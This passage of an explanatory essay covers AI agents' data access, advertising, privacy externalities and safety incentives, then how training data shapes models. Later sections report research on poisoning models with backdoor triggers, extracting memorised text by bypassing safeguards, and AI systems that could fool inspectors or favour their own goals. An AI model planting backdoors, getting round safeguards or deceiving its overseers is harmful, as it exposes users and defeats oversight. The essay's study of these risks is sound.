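Amazon also has commercial reasons to refuse. It earned $47 billion from advertising in the first nine months of 2025, according to Practical Ecommerce, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the sponsored listings. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, buys products from other retailers' sites. Gehan and McLaughlin report that some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without permission. Amazon says the feature identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Refusing Muse probably costs Amazon little for now because, as TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* points out, few people buy things through agents.

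Other retailers made a different choice. Kumari's *Meta's personal AI assistant Muse arrives on Apple, Android smartwatches* lists Walmart, Best Buy, Instacart and Expedia among the companies with connections to Muse. Companies that attract fewer shoppers than Amazon may have more to gain from the customers an agent brings. Amazon has not ruled out cooperation, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that it is talking to other companies that want to run shopping agents.

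The law has not yet settled who decides whether an AI agent may use a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on its site, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court vacated that order on 4 August, according to Ivinco's *Amazon's Walled Garden Strategy for AI Shopping* (2026). Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes a recent ruling that weakened Amazon's position under anti-hacking law but left room for claims based on its terms of service. SC Media reports that a court dismissed the case, but that Amazon may still block agents that break its terms.

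Blocking competitors' access makes a company's own data more valuable. Gemini Spark can read Gmail without a competitor's permission, and Amazon's agents can use Amazon's purchase histories. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to seek access to other companies' data while restricting access to their own.

### Advertising

Advertising can reward a company for knowing more than a task requires. An assistant needs a date and the number of guests to book a restaurant, but a jeweller would pay to know that the dinner is for an anniversary.

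Meta makes the broadest use of conversations for this purpose. Since 16 December 2025 it has used people's interactions with its chatbot, Meta AI, to personalise the content and ads they see across its services. Axios reports that this includes some interactions through Meta's smart glasses, and that Meta excludes conversations about some sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion. Under that rule, the patient's questions about her cardiologist should not affect her ads, but a question about walking shoes could. The policy concerns Meta AI and is not evidence that Meta targets ads using the mail that Muse reads. Meta can also earn money from Muse without ads, since it sells subscriptions to the agent for $20 and $100 a month in the United States, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

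OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. It planned to put labelled ads below answers and match them to the current conversation, which requires less user history than Meta's approach. Users could turn off further personalisation. OpenAI said that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers and that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

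In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would have no ads. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for making people use the assistant longer and more often, although the most useful conversation might be short.

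Anthropic and OpenAI disagree mainly about whether a company can keep its promises once it depends on advertising revenue. Anthropic argues that advertising tends to expand and blur boundaries that were once clear. Meta's decision to use AI chats for ad targeting fits that argument, although Meta already earned nearly all its revenue from ads. Anthropic offers no measurement of how ads change an assistant's answers. It acknowledges that ads users choose to see might avoid some of the problems, and it doesn't rule out changing its own policy. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, because it earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts.

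Anthropic forgoes advertising but still seeks broader access. Claude's connection to bank accounts has no ads or sponsored recommendations, and usefulness and switching costs were reason enough to build both it and Duet. A company without ads has less to gain from a detailed profile of what someone might buy, but it still benefits when its assistant can see that person's accounts.

### Data that fades or moves to a rival

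Some economists doubt that data protects companies for long. Hagiu and Wright argue in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually overestimate the advantage it gives, partly because a product may learn most of what it needs quickly. A smart thermostat soon learns what temperatures a household likes, which helps explain why Nest has strong competitors. An assistant might learn just as quickly that the patient prefers morning appointments.

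Better general technology can also replace personal history. Users of Dragon, a speech-recognition program, once had to train it to recognise their voices. Later systems learned from large existing databases and needed little or no training from each user, so many companies could offer the same service. If general models become better at working out from a few messages what people want, years of stored memories may lose value in the same way.

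Other information expires, such as the time of an appointment once it has passed. A company's store of old data is then less of an obstacle to its rivals. The company also has more reason to want continuous access, because its assistant has to keep reading the calendar to stay useful.

People can also take some of their data to a rival. The patient can connect her Google calendar to a new assistant in a few minutes. Memories are harder to move because the old assistant's maker holds them. Anthropic lets users import them by asking the old assistant to write down what it remembers and giving the text to Claude, but that text may be incomplete. The patient would still have to set up her scheduled tasks and permissions again.

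Switching assistants is harder for businesses. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, asks how easily a company could move to Claude after its employees' use had improved its customised version of ChatGPT. He also asks whether a right to move data should cover activity logs. The employees' questions belong to the customer, but the logs also contain the provider's data, which could help a competitor.

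The effects of data sharing between companies depend on how they share it. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, a single transfer when the entrant arrives removes the incumbent's head start, and the better service takes the whole market, including people who would have preferred the other one. Continuous sharing in both directions lets both services survive. Hagiu and Wright find that compulsory sharing can also hurt customers, because an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to win them over with low prices beforehand.

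Moving memories to a rival assistant makes it easier to leave, but it also creates another copy. Unless the patient deletes the originals, two companies will have a record that she sees a cardiologist.

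## Whether prices and consent keep data collection in check

A patient who gives a second company access to her mailbox gets a second assistant in return. On an optimistic view, this exchange is fair because people trade data for services they value and can refuse access if they dislike the terms. On this view, companies also have a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching, because they lose customers if they misuse data.

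Some evidence supports the view that prices and consent keep data collection in check. Several studies have found that most people will pay little to protect their privacy. Millions of people set up Meta's Muse, although many others said they would never trust Meta with their data. Some economists go further and argue that markets produce too little data sharing, because data helps companies innovate and use resources better.

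Suppose a company values each unit of information about a person at 1. If she values keeping that unit private at 0.5, any price between 0.5 and 1 leaves both better off, so she sells. If she values keeping it private at 1.5, no price suits both, and the information stays private. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, accept that a simple market gives the best outcome here, provided that one person's data reveals nothing about anyone else. The result also requires that she understand what she is agreeing to and that the company bear the cost of any harm it causes.

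### Data that many companies can use at once

The best argument for wide access is that data is non-rival, so sharing it with one firm leaves just as much for the others. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which a firm's output is

Y = D^η L

where L is labour, D is the data the firm can use, and η is a small positive number. Suppose a hundred firms have equal amounts of data, all of it equally useful to every firm, and η is 0.06. If they share everything, each has a hundred times as much data, and its output rises by about 32% without any extra work. Keeping data apart therefore has a real cost, even after allowing for some loss of privacy.

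Jones and Tonetti then asked who should control the data. Firms that own it use too much of it themselves, because they ignore their customers' wish for privacy. They also share too little with other firms, because a competitor could use the data to replace them. Consumers who own their data don't have that fear, so they can sell it to many firms. They can also hold some back when privacy matters more to them. In the model, this comes close to the best possible outcome. A ban on sharing protects privacy but gives up most of the gains from sharing.

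By this reasoning, a patient who connects her Gmail account to an assistant made by one of Google's rivals is doing something useful, and Amazon appears to be hoarding data when it refuses to let Muse see purchase histories. Wide access isn't in itself a sign that the market has failed. But the consumers in Jones and Tonetti's model control information about their own purchases, while much of what people actually share is also about others.

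### When one person's data reveals another's

Acemoglu and colleagues study this problem, known as a data externality, in which one person's data sharing affects others who did not agree to it. Their simplest case has two people, such as the patient and her daughter. Suppose a company wants to estimate each woman's risk of heart disease. Each risk is a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is ρ. Each person's data gives the company a signal equal to her true risk plus random noise with variance 1.

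Before the company has any data, the variance of its error in estimating the daughter's risk is 1. The information it gains is the amount by which signals reduce that variance. A single signal reduces it by the squared covariance between the signal and the daughter's risk, divided by 2, the signal's variance.

| Who shares data | Information about the daughter | With ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the daughter | 1/2 | 0.50 |
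| Only her mother | ρ²/2 | 0.32 |
| Both | 2/(4 − ρ²) | 0.60 |

If the two risks were unrelated, the daughter's own data would add 0.50. With a correlation of 0.8 and her mother already sharing, it adds only about 0.28. She has less left to protect, so the company can pay her less.

The low price can lead to sales by people who would otherwise refuse. Suppose the mother values her privacy at 0.5 per unit and the daughter values hers at 1.5. If their risks were unrelated, the daughter would want at least 0.75 for information worth 0.50 to the company, so she would not sell. Once her mother has shared her own data, the daughter will accept 0.41. The company can also cut what it pays the mother from 0.25 to 0.14, because the daughter's data now reveals part of the mother's risk. The company makes 0.64 by buying from both, compared with 0.57 by buying only from the mother.

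The daughter ends up 0.48 worse off whether she sells or refuses. Someone who saw only the sale might conclude that she cares little about privacy, although she values it more than the company values her data. VoxEU's *can we have too much data*, a plainer account of the same research, concludes more generally that people's willingness to sell their data doesn't reveal how much they value their privacy.

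If the daughter values her privacy at 3, paying her is no longer worthwhile for the company. It buys from the mother alone and still learns 0.32 about the daughter. The company gains 0.57, the mother breaks even and the daughter loses 0.96. The three together are 0.39 worse off than if the company had bought nothing, so in this case closing the market would help.

A correlation of 0.8 is much higher than one would expect between a mother's and a daughter's risk of heart disease. With a correlation of 0.5, the daughter's data would still add 0.41, so one relative makes little difference to the price. But a large company has data on many similar people. If ten others shared their data, and the correlation between any two people's risks were 0.5, the daughter's own data would add only about 0.23.

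The result depends on people valuing privacy differently. If nobody values it more than the company values the data, selling is still efficient, and the externality only moves money from users to the company. The outcome can also be efficient when everyone is alike. Problems arise mainly when people who care little about privacy reveal information about people who care a lot.

Competition between companies does not reliably solve this. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can make people worse off overall, because a rival company's offer doesn't make anyone pay for what one person's data reveals about others. Their work is theoretical, and they call for studies that measure the value of privacy when other people's data reveals so much about a person. Their finding also applies better to advertising and personal profiles than to training a general model, where a company may want to learn how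 people write emails and have no interest in facts about a particular person.

### An inbox full of other people's messages

A mailbox reveals other people much more directly. If the daughter has written to her mother that she will be free on Thursday, and the mother connects her account, the assistant can read the message whether or not the daughter uses an assistant herself. The company doesn't have to infer the daughter's plans from her mother's habits. The daughter's own copy would add nothing if she later connected her mailbox to the same service, so keeping her mailbox closed does not protect the message.

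Messages to groups are even harder to keep private. Suppose each of 20 recipients has a 10% chance of having connected their mailbox to an assistant, independently of the others. The chance that at least one assistant can read the message is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The sender would have to know the settings of all 20 people to prevent this.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal is an earlier example of how sharing one person's data can expose other people's. According to VoxEU, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality app that could read their posts and messages. The app also revealed information about their connections, and the political consultancy could eventually infer details about more than 50 million users, or about 185 for each person who installed the app.

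People may also give away their friends' information for little in return. For *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. Students were much more likely to give real addresses when offered a pizza to share. Because the addresses belonged to the friends, the study provides little evidence of what those friends would have wanted in return, although economists often cite it as evidence that people put a low price on privacy.

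If a mother shares her daughter's message with an AI system, removing the mother's name can hide her identity from someone who reads the stored conversation, but the message may still identify the daughter. The company would also have to remove or protect what the text says about other people, which is difficult when the user has asked about them.

### Presets and notices

People who do agree may not have made much of a choice. Companies often set a default for whether they may train on conversations, and experiments with similar choices suggest that defaults have a large effect. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about future surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, compared with about 96% when they had to tick a box to opt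 out.

The experiment can't show which figure is closer to what people wanted. Some may have ignored the box, and others may have taken the preset as a recommendation. But for about half the participants, the recorded answer seems to have depended on how the form presented the choice. A company that turns training on by default therefore can't assume that everyone who leaves it on decided in favour of it.

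Adding an extra step to refusing can have a similar effect. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the refusal button from the first page of pop-ups asking to use tracking cookies raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants and concerned cookies, so the size of the effect may differ for AI training. The result is still relevant to Anthropic's 2025 pop-up, where refusing also took an extra step.

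Longer notices are unlikely to help much. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the policy of every new site she visited. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

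Most people may not need to read the terms if a few experts and journalists do, because a company that hid an outrageous clause would get bad publicity. Google's new search setting did get wide press coverage. But this check works best when the terms are easy to summarise, and reports disagreed even about Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's rule for connected Google apps is harder to summarise, because it treats an email differently from an answer that repeats it.

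Some developers also doubt that users are weighing the risks. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024 for *We are not Future-ready*. One said that users and employees were becoming less critical of what happened to their data because they wanted the new functions. Another said that companies "just want to collect more and more data", on the general understanding that more is better. The developers knew of many ways to protect privacy but reported using few beyond common ones such as anonymisation. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so these views may not be typical, and the interviews did not test how users behave.

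Better notices and neutral default settings would help the mother make a choice that suits her, but they would not inform the daughter, who never sees the screen. The daughter also has no subscription, so she can't punish the company by cancelling.

### Whether competition pays for safety

The daughter's position is both a safety and a privacy problem. If an assistant sends her medical details to the wrong person, she is harmed, but the company's paying customer may not notice. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) extend the idea of an externality to cover what a system does as well as what it infers.

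The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace, and many possible harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when a system helps someone make non-consensual intimate images, the harm to the victim isn't part of the cost of developing the product. Competition can make this worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. This edition covers risks at the frontier of AI and excludes privacy as such, but the reasoning applies to any harm that a company doesn't pay for.

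According to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the pressure is strongest in markets with high fixed costs, low costs for each additional user, and products that become more valuable as more people use them. Opinions differ on how companies will respond. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert expects market pressure to push firms to release models even when they know that severe harm is likely. Another predicts that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash that would follow.

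*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how competition can instead increase spending on safety. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by collecting more data for safety training.

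The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm next decides how much training to add, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/K^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from safety errors before additional training, K is the effective amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces errors. If the provider's own training falls short, each firm adds data until

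K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price per unit of data and A is the profit a firm gains when its unit cost falls slightly.

Competition makes A larger than it would be if the agencies maximised their joint profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets the agency sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when they move. With four agencies, β = 1 and product substitutability of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), each agency uses about 41% more safety data than would maximise joint profit.

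Even that may not be enough. In the same example, the firms use about 6% less data than would maximise the combined benefit to firms and customers. Adding competitors can also reduce safety, because each firm then has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the data. Going from two firms to four cuts each firm's safety data by about an eighth, unless the provider makes up the difference.

The provider may do too little because it receives only part of the benefit from its work. Suppose it charges by subscription, gets half the gain in negotiations, and must quadruple its data to double the benefit to the firms. It then collects only a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding data of their own. Each firm then pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

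These results rest on several assumptions:

- There is one provider, and the competing firms are alike. Tsoy argues that having several providers would mainly lower the fees.
- The firms bear the cost of safety errors through lost reputation or fines, while the provider bears none directly.
- AI lowers costs modestly and does not let one firm drive the others out.
- More data steadily reduces errors, and catastrophic risks are outside the model.
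- The main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from safety errors. Tsoy adds this harm in an extension.

The second assumption largely explains why Tsoy is more optimistic than Bengio and colleagues. His firms invest because accidents cost them money, whereas Bengio and colleagues are concerned with harms that cost the company little. In the formula, if firms pay only a quarter of the cost of their errors, b is a quarter as large, and with β = 1 they use half as much safety data. Competition can make a firm respond more strongly to the costs it pays, but it gives the firm no reason to count the daughter's losses unless she can make the firm bear some of them.

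The model also fits a travel agency's chatbot better than a personal agent. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic develop their own models and sell assistants directly to users, so they are both provider and firm. Their products differ in what they can read and do, as in the two-company game, but Tsoy's firms do not choose how much access to ask for. Tsoy's firms make their products safer by collecting more data, including private data from their own business, and the model does not account for any loss of privacy. A company that applied the same method to a mailbox assistant might want to prevent mistakes by training on more of its users' mail, including messages from people who never agreed to it.

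## How wider training data changes what a model knows and does

Training a model on users' mail can make it better at handling mail, but the model may learn to repeat some of what people wrote. Outsiders can plant documents in a broader training set to change how the model behaves, and the set may contain technical knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. It also includes a great deal of writing about AI, which may influence how a model acts when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

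Researchers have studied all four effects mostly in small models whose training data is public, because commercial developers rarely disclose what they train on.

### Memorised personal details

After the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators published many of its employees' emails, which became training data for several language models. For *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers prompted one of these models, GPT-J-6B, 5,000 times with an email header that had nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject". In an average run, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. The researchers had to check each address against the training data, because a model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one, whether or not it exists.

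A model that reproduces part of its training data has memorised it. A model can predict the end of a common phrase from general knowledge of English, but no general rule gives the last four digits of a phone number, so training can reduce the loss on those digits only by storing them in the parameters.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce personal details from their training data. They found 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in the Pile, a public training set. They then gave Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and checked whether the most likely continuation was that detail. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced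 2.7%. The largest model reproduced about 20% of the email addresses but less than 5% of the phone numbers. Guessing may explain part of that difference, since an email address often contains a name that appears just before it.

Someone who has the 80 tokens before a phone number often has the number too, so this test may overstate the practical danger. The Enron result is more worrying in this respect, because the researchers supplied no text from the emails.

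How often a detail appears in the training data also affects whether a model memorises it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same web text, but inserted biographies, book passages and other material into the data for one model in each pair. They randomly chose how often each insertion appeared, from not at all to 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the training set, so a model was less likely to memorise a password that appeared once in the larger set than one that appeared once in the smaller set. Models could also forget material that appeared only early in training.

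Collecting more data can therefore make a model less likely to output any one person's details, even though its training data includes details about more people. But developers usually enlarge the model at the same time, and larger models memorise more. Neither study shows which effect is stronger in a commercial model.

Email is risky training data because it often repeats personal details, which a model can then memorise. A person's messages may all end with the same phone number, and each reply may quote the messages before it. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, since near-copies can also lead to memorisation, according to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026).

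The danger is greater when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised collection. *TRAP* (2026) lists patient records, hiring files and support tickets among the material that organisations now use for this. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes an experiment on two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, fine-tuned on text containing phone numbers. When given the text before a number that had appeared only once, the Llama model produced the right number 33.5% of the time and the Qwen model 44.8%. The Qwen model recovered over 94% of the numbers that had appeared five times. A hospital that fine-tuned an assistant on its appointment letters would risk exposing patients' details in the same way.

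One person's data can also change how much a model repeats about someone else. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports experiments on models fine-tuned on encyclopaedia passages with email addresses inserted. Adding some addresses increased memorisation of others by as much as 7.5 times. Removing addresses could also cause a model to memorise others it had not memorised before. If a patient has her data removed and the company retrains its model, the new model could therefore expose another patient's data.

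Commercial assistants have safeguards against repeating training text, but people can sometimes get round them. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025, giving them the opening words of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

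A language model is more likely to reproduce a famous novel than a private email, because the web contains many copies and quotations of the novel. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used a Llama 3 model to reconstruct almost all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, but could extract less from less popular books. A model is unlikely to repeat verbatim an appointment reminder that appears only once among trillions of training tokens.

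Tests for exact copies can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had essentially no chance of reproducing exactly but about an 86% chance of reproducing with five or fewer small edits. A sentence about someone's heart condition can still reveal it after several words change, though one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

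### Documents planted by strangers

Developers collect much of their training data from websites that anyone can create or edit, so strangers can poison the data by adding documents designed to change the resulting model. Attackers often try to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Unlike a hostile email, which can mislead an assistant that reads it, a poisoned training document can affect everyone who uses the model.

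Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. That would make large models hard to poison, because 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

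The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A loss of 1.94, like Chinchilla's, gives a perplexity of about 7, while gibberish has a much higher one. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by over 200 for every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

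The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

These findings seem to conflict with *Hubble*, where a larger training set weakened a model's memorisation. The difference may be because the poisoned documents all teach the same simple rule, whereas a password is an exact string that the rest of the data does not reinforce. Neither study tested this explanation.

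Producing gibberish is a limited harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a similar number of documents could teach an agent to leak files, which may be harder to learn. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate test, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

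A developer cannot rely on the size of its training set to protect its model from planted documents. Each new source gives an attacker more places to plant them, while the number needed for an attack to succeed may stay about the same. Training on users' conversations adds one of these sources, because anyone can open an account and write to the assistant.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also filter training data to keep a model from learning something dangerous. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can often undo that training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

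The filter first searched every document for terms that a language model had compiled from specialist biology papers. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. Another version passed some of these documents to a small classifier, which removed only those whose content looked dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

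O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models' dangerous knowledge using proxy questions that were not especially dangerous themselves. A model could have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they could not compare the possible answers. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

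The researchers next tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. An attacker could train for longer, but would need suitable text, which may be expensive to assemble.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information along with the question. They wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the passages. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

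An assistant with web search could find some of what its developer had filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, so the assistant might add little. It might add more when the information is scattered across many papers and the assistant can put it together. Developers who control access to their models could also take advantage of retrieval by training on filtered data and giving only trusted users a database of the missing material.

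The experiments used multiple-choice questions and fairly weak models, so they do not show how much filtering would hinder someone trying to make a weapon. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without specialist knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a filter can remove.

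### Text about how AI behaves

Stories about AI often involve machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, and researchers write about these possibilities in order to prevent them. A language model learns from this text what an AI is likely to do, and the developer then tells it that it is an AI. Some researchers worry that models will become misaligned, or pursue aims their developers did not intend, partly because so much of their training data describes AI this way.

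Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

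They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the rest to test whether the effect would carry over to new ones. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before the later training that turns it into an assistant.

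| Training data | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither the models trained on ordinary text nor those trained with added misalignment documents strongly preferred bad behaviour. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is mixed, and much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share considerably, but adding more bad examples raised it by only six percentage points and had no effect in the other scenarios.

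The benefit of good examples also lasted through later training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the first training stage worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, though it lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

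Less predictably, the finished model that had seen the bad examples throughout training made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier for later training to correct if the model sees it early. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage, the increase in misaligned choices lasted.

A model that picks the better of two written options may still behave badly as an agent over a long task. The experiment also left out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train models to reason. But the experiment suggests that the content of the data matters more here than its quantity. A developer who keeps collecting whatever the web contains does not control the balance between good and bad examples.

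### The argument for systems that don't model people

Tice and colleagues improved a model's behaviour by adding synthetic documents to its training data. In 2019, by contrast, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that powerful systems might be safer if they learned as little as possible about people.

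"Thoughts on Human Models" uses the term "human model" to mean a system's representation of how people think or judge, such as a prediction of whether someone will approve of a plan. The essay's main concern is that people can't easily check a system that knows what they like. Suppose a system designs a transport network for a new city. If it knows a lot about transport and nothing about inspectors, a design that looks good to an inspector probably is good. If it has also learned what impresses inspectors, it may produce a bad design that looks good.

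Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the inspector approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%, chance of being good. If the system learns to make bad designs more appealing, so that she approves 60% of them even though she is just as careful, that chance falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

The same concern applies to *Alignment Pretraining*, since the researchers wrote the good examples to match many of the test scenarios. A model could learn from them which answers look aligned without becoming more aligned. The model also improved on scenarios with no matching documents, which makes this less likely, but those scenarios still asked it to choose between written options.

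Kumar and Garrabrant give several other reasons for avoiding human models:

- A programming mistake could do more damage in a system that represents human values. In an extreme case, reversing a sign could make it pursue what people most want to avoid.
- Knowledge of human psychology would help a system manipulate people or hide what it was doing.
- If a system cares about human values, others could threaten those values to control it.
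- A detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.
- A system that predicts people, who pursue goals, might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little to the risk.

They don't consider the argument decisive, and they offer no experiments to support it. They also describe serious difficulties with their proposal. A system that knows nothing about people may be able to prove theorems, but someone has to turn its abilities into something people want. Instructions alone are a poor substitute for understanding people. For example, a transport system told only to minimise average journey times might remove a little-used stop outside a hospital. A system that understood people would be more likely to recognise the problem.

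Avoiding human models completely may be impossible. Transport networks serve people, so working on one reveals something about them, and even abstract puzzles carry some information about their designers. Human oversight causes a similar problem, because a system that learns to satisfy its overseers will probably also learn about them. Giving up that oversight could reduce safety more than avoiding human models would improve it.

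Commercial developers have moved towards modelling people. They begin with human writing, which teaches a model a wide range of skills. Many then use a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer and closely resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model. Customers favour this too, since an assistant that can judge how a manager will react to a note is more useful than one that can't. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that modelling people may give better performance on many tasks, and a company that avoided it could lose customers to one that didn't.

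Training on problems with checkable answers reduces the role of human approval but does not remove the system's models of humans. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, began as a language model that had already learned from human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead. This might suit a system for a narrow technical job, but it would work poorly for an assistant that answers email.

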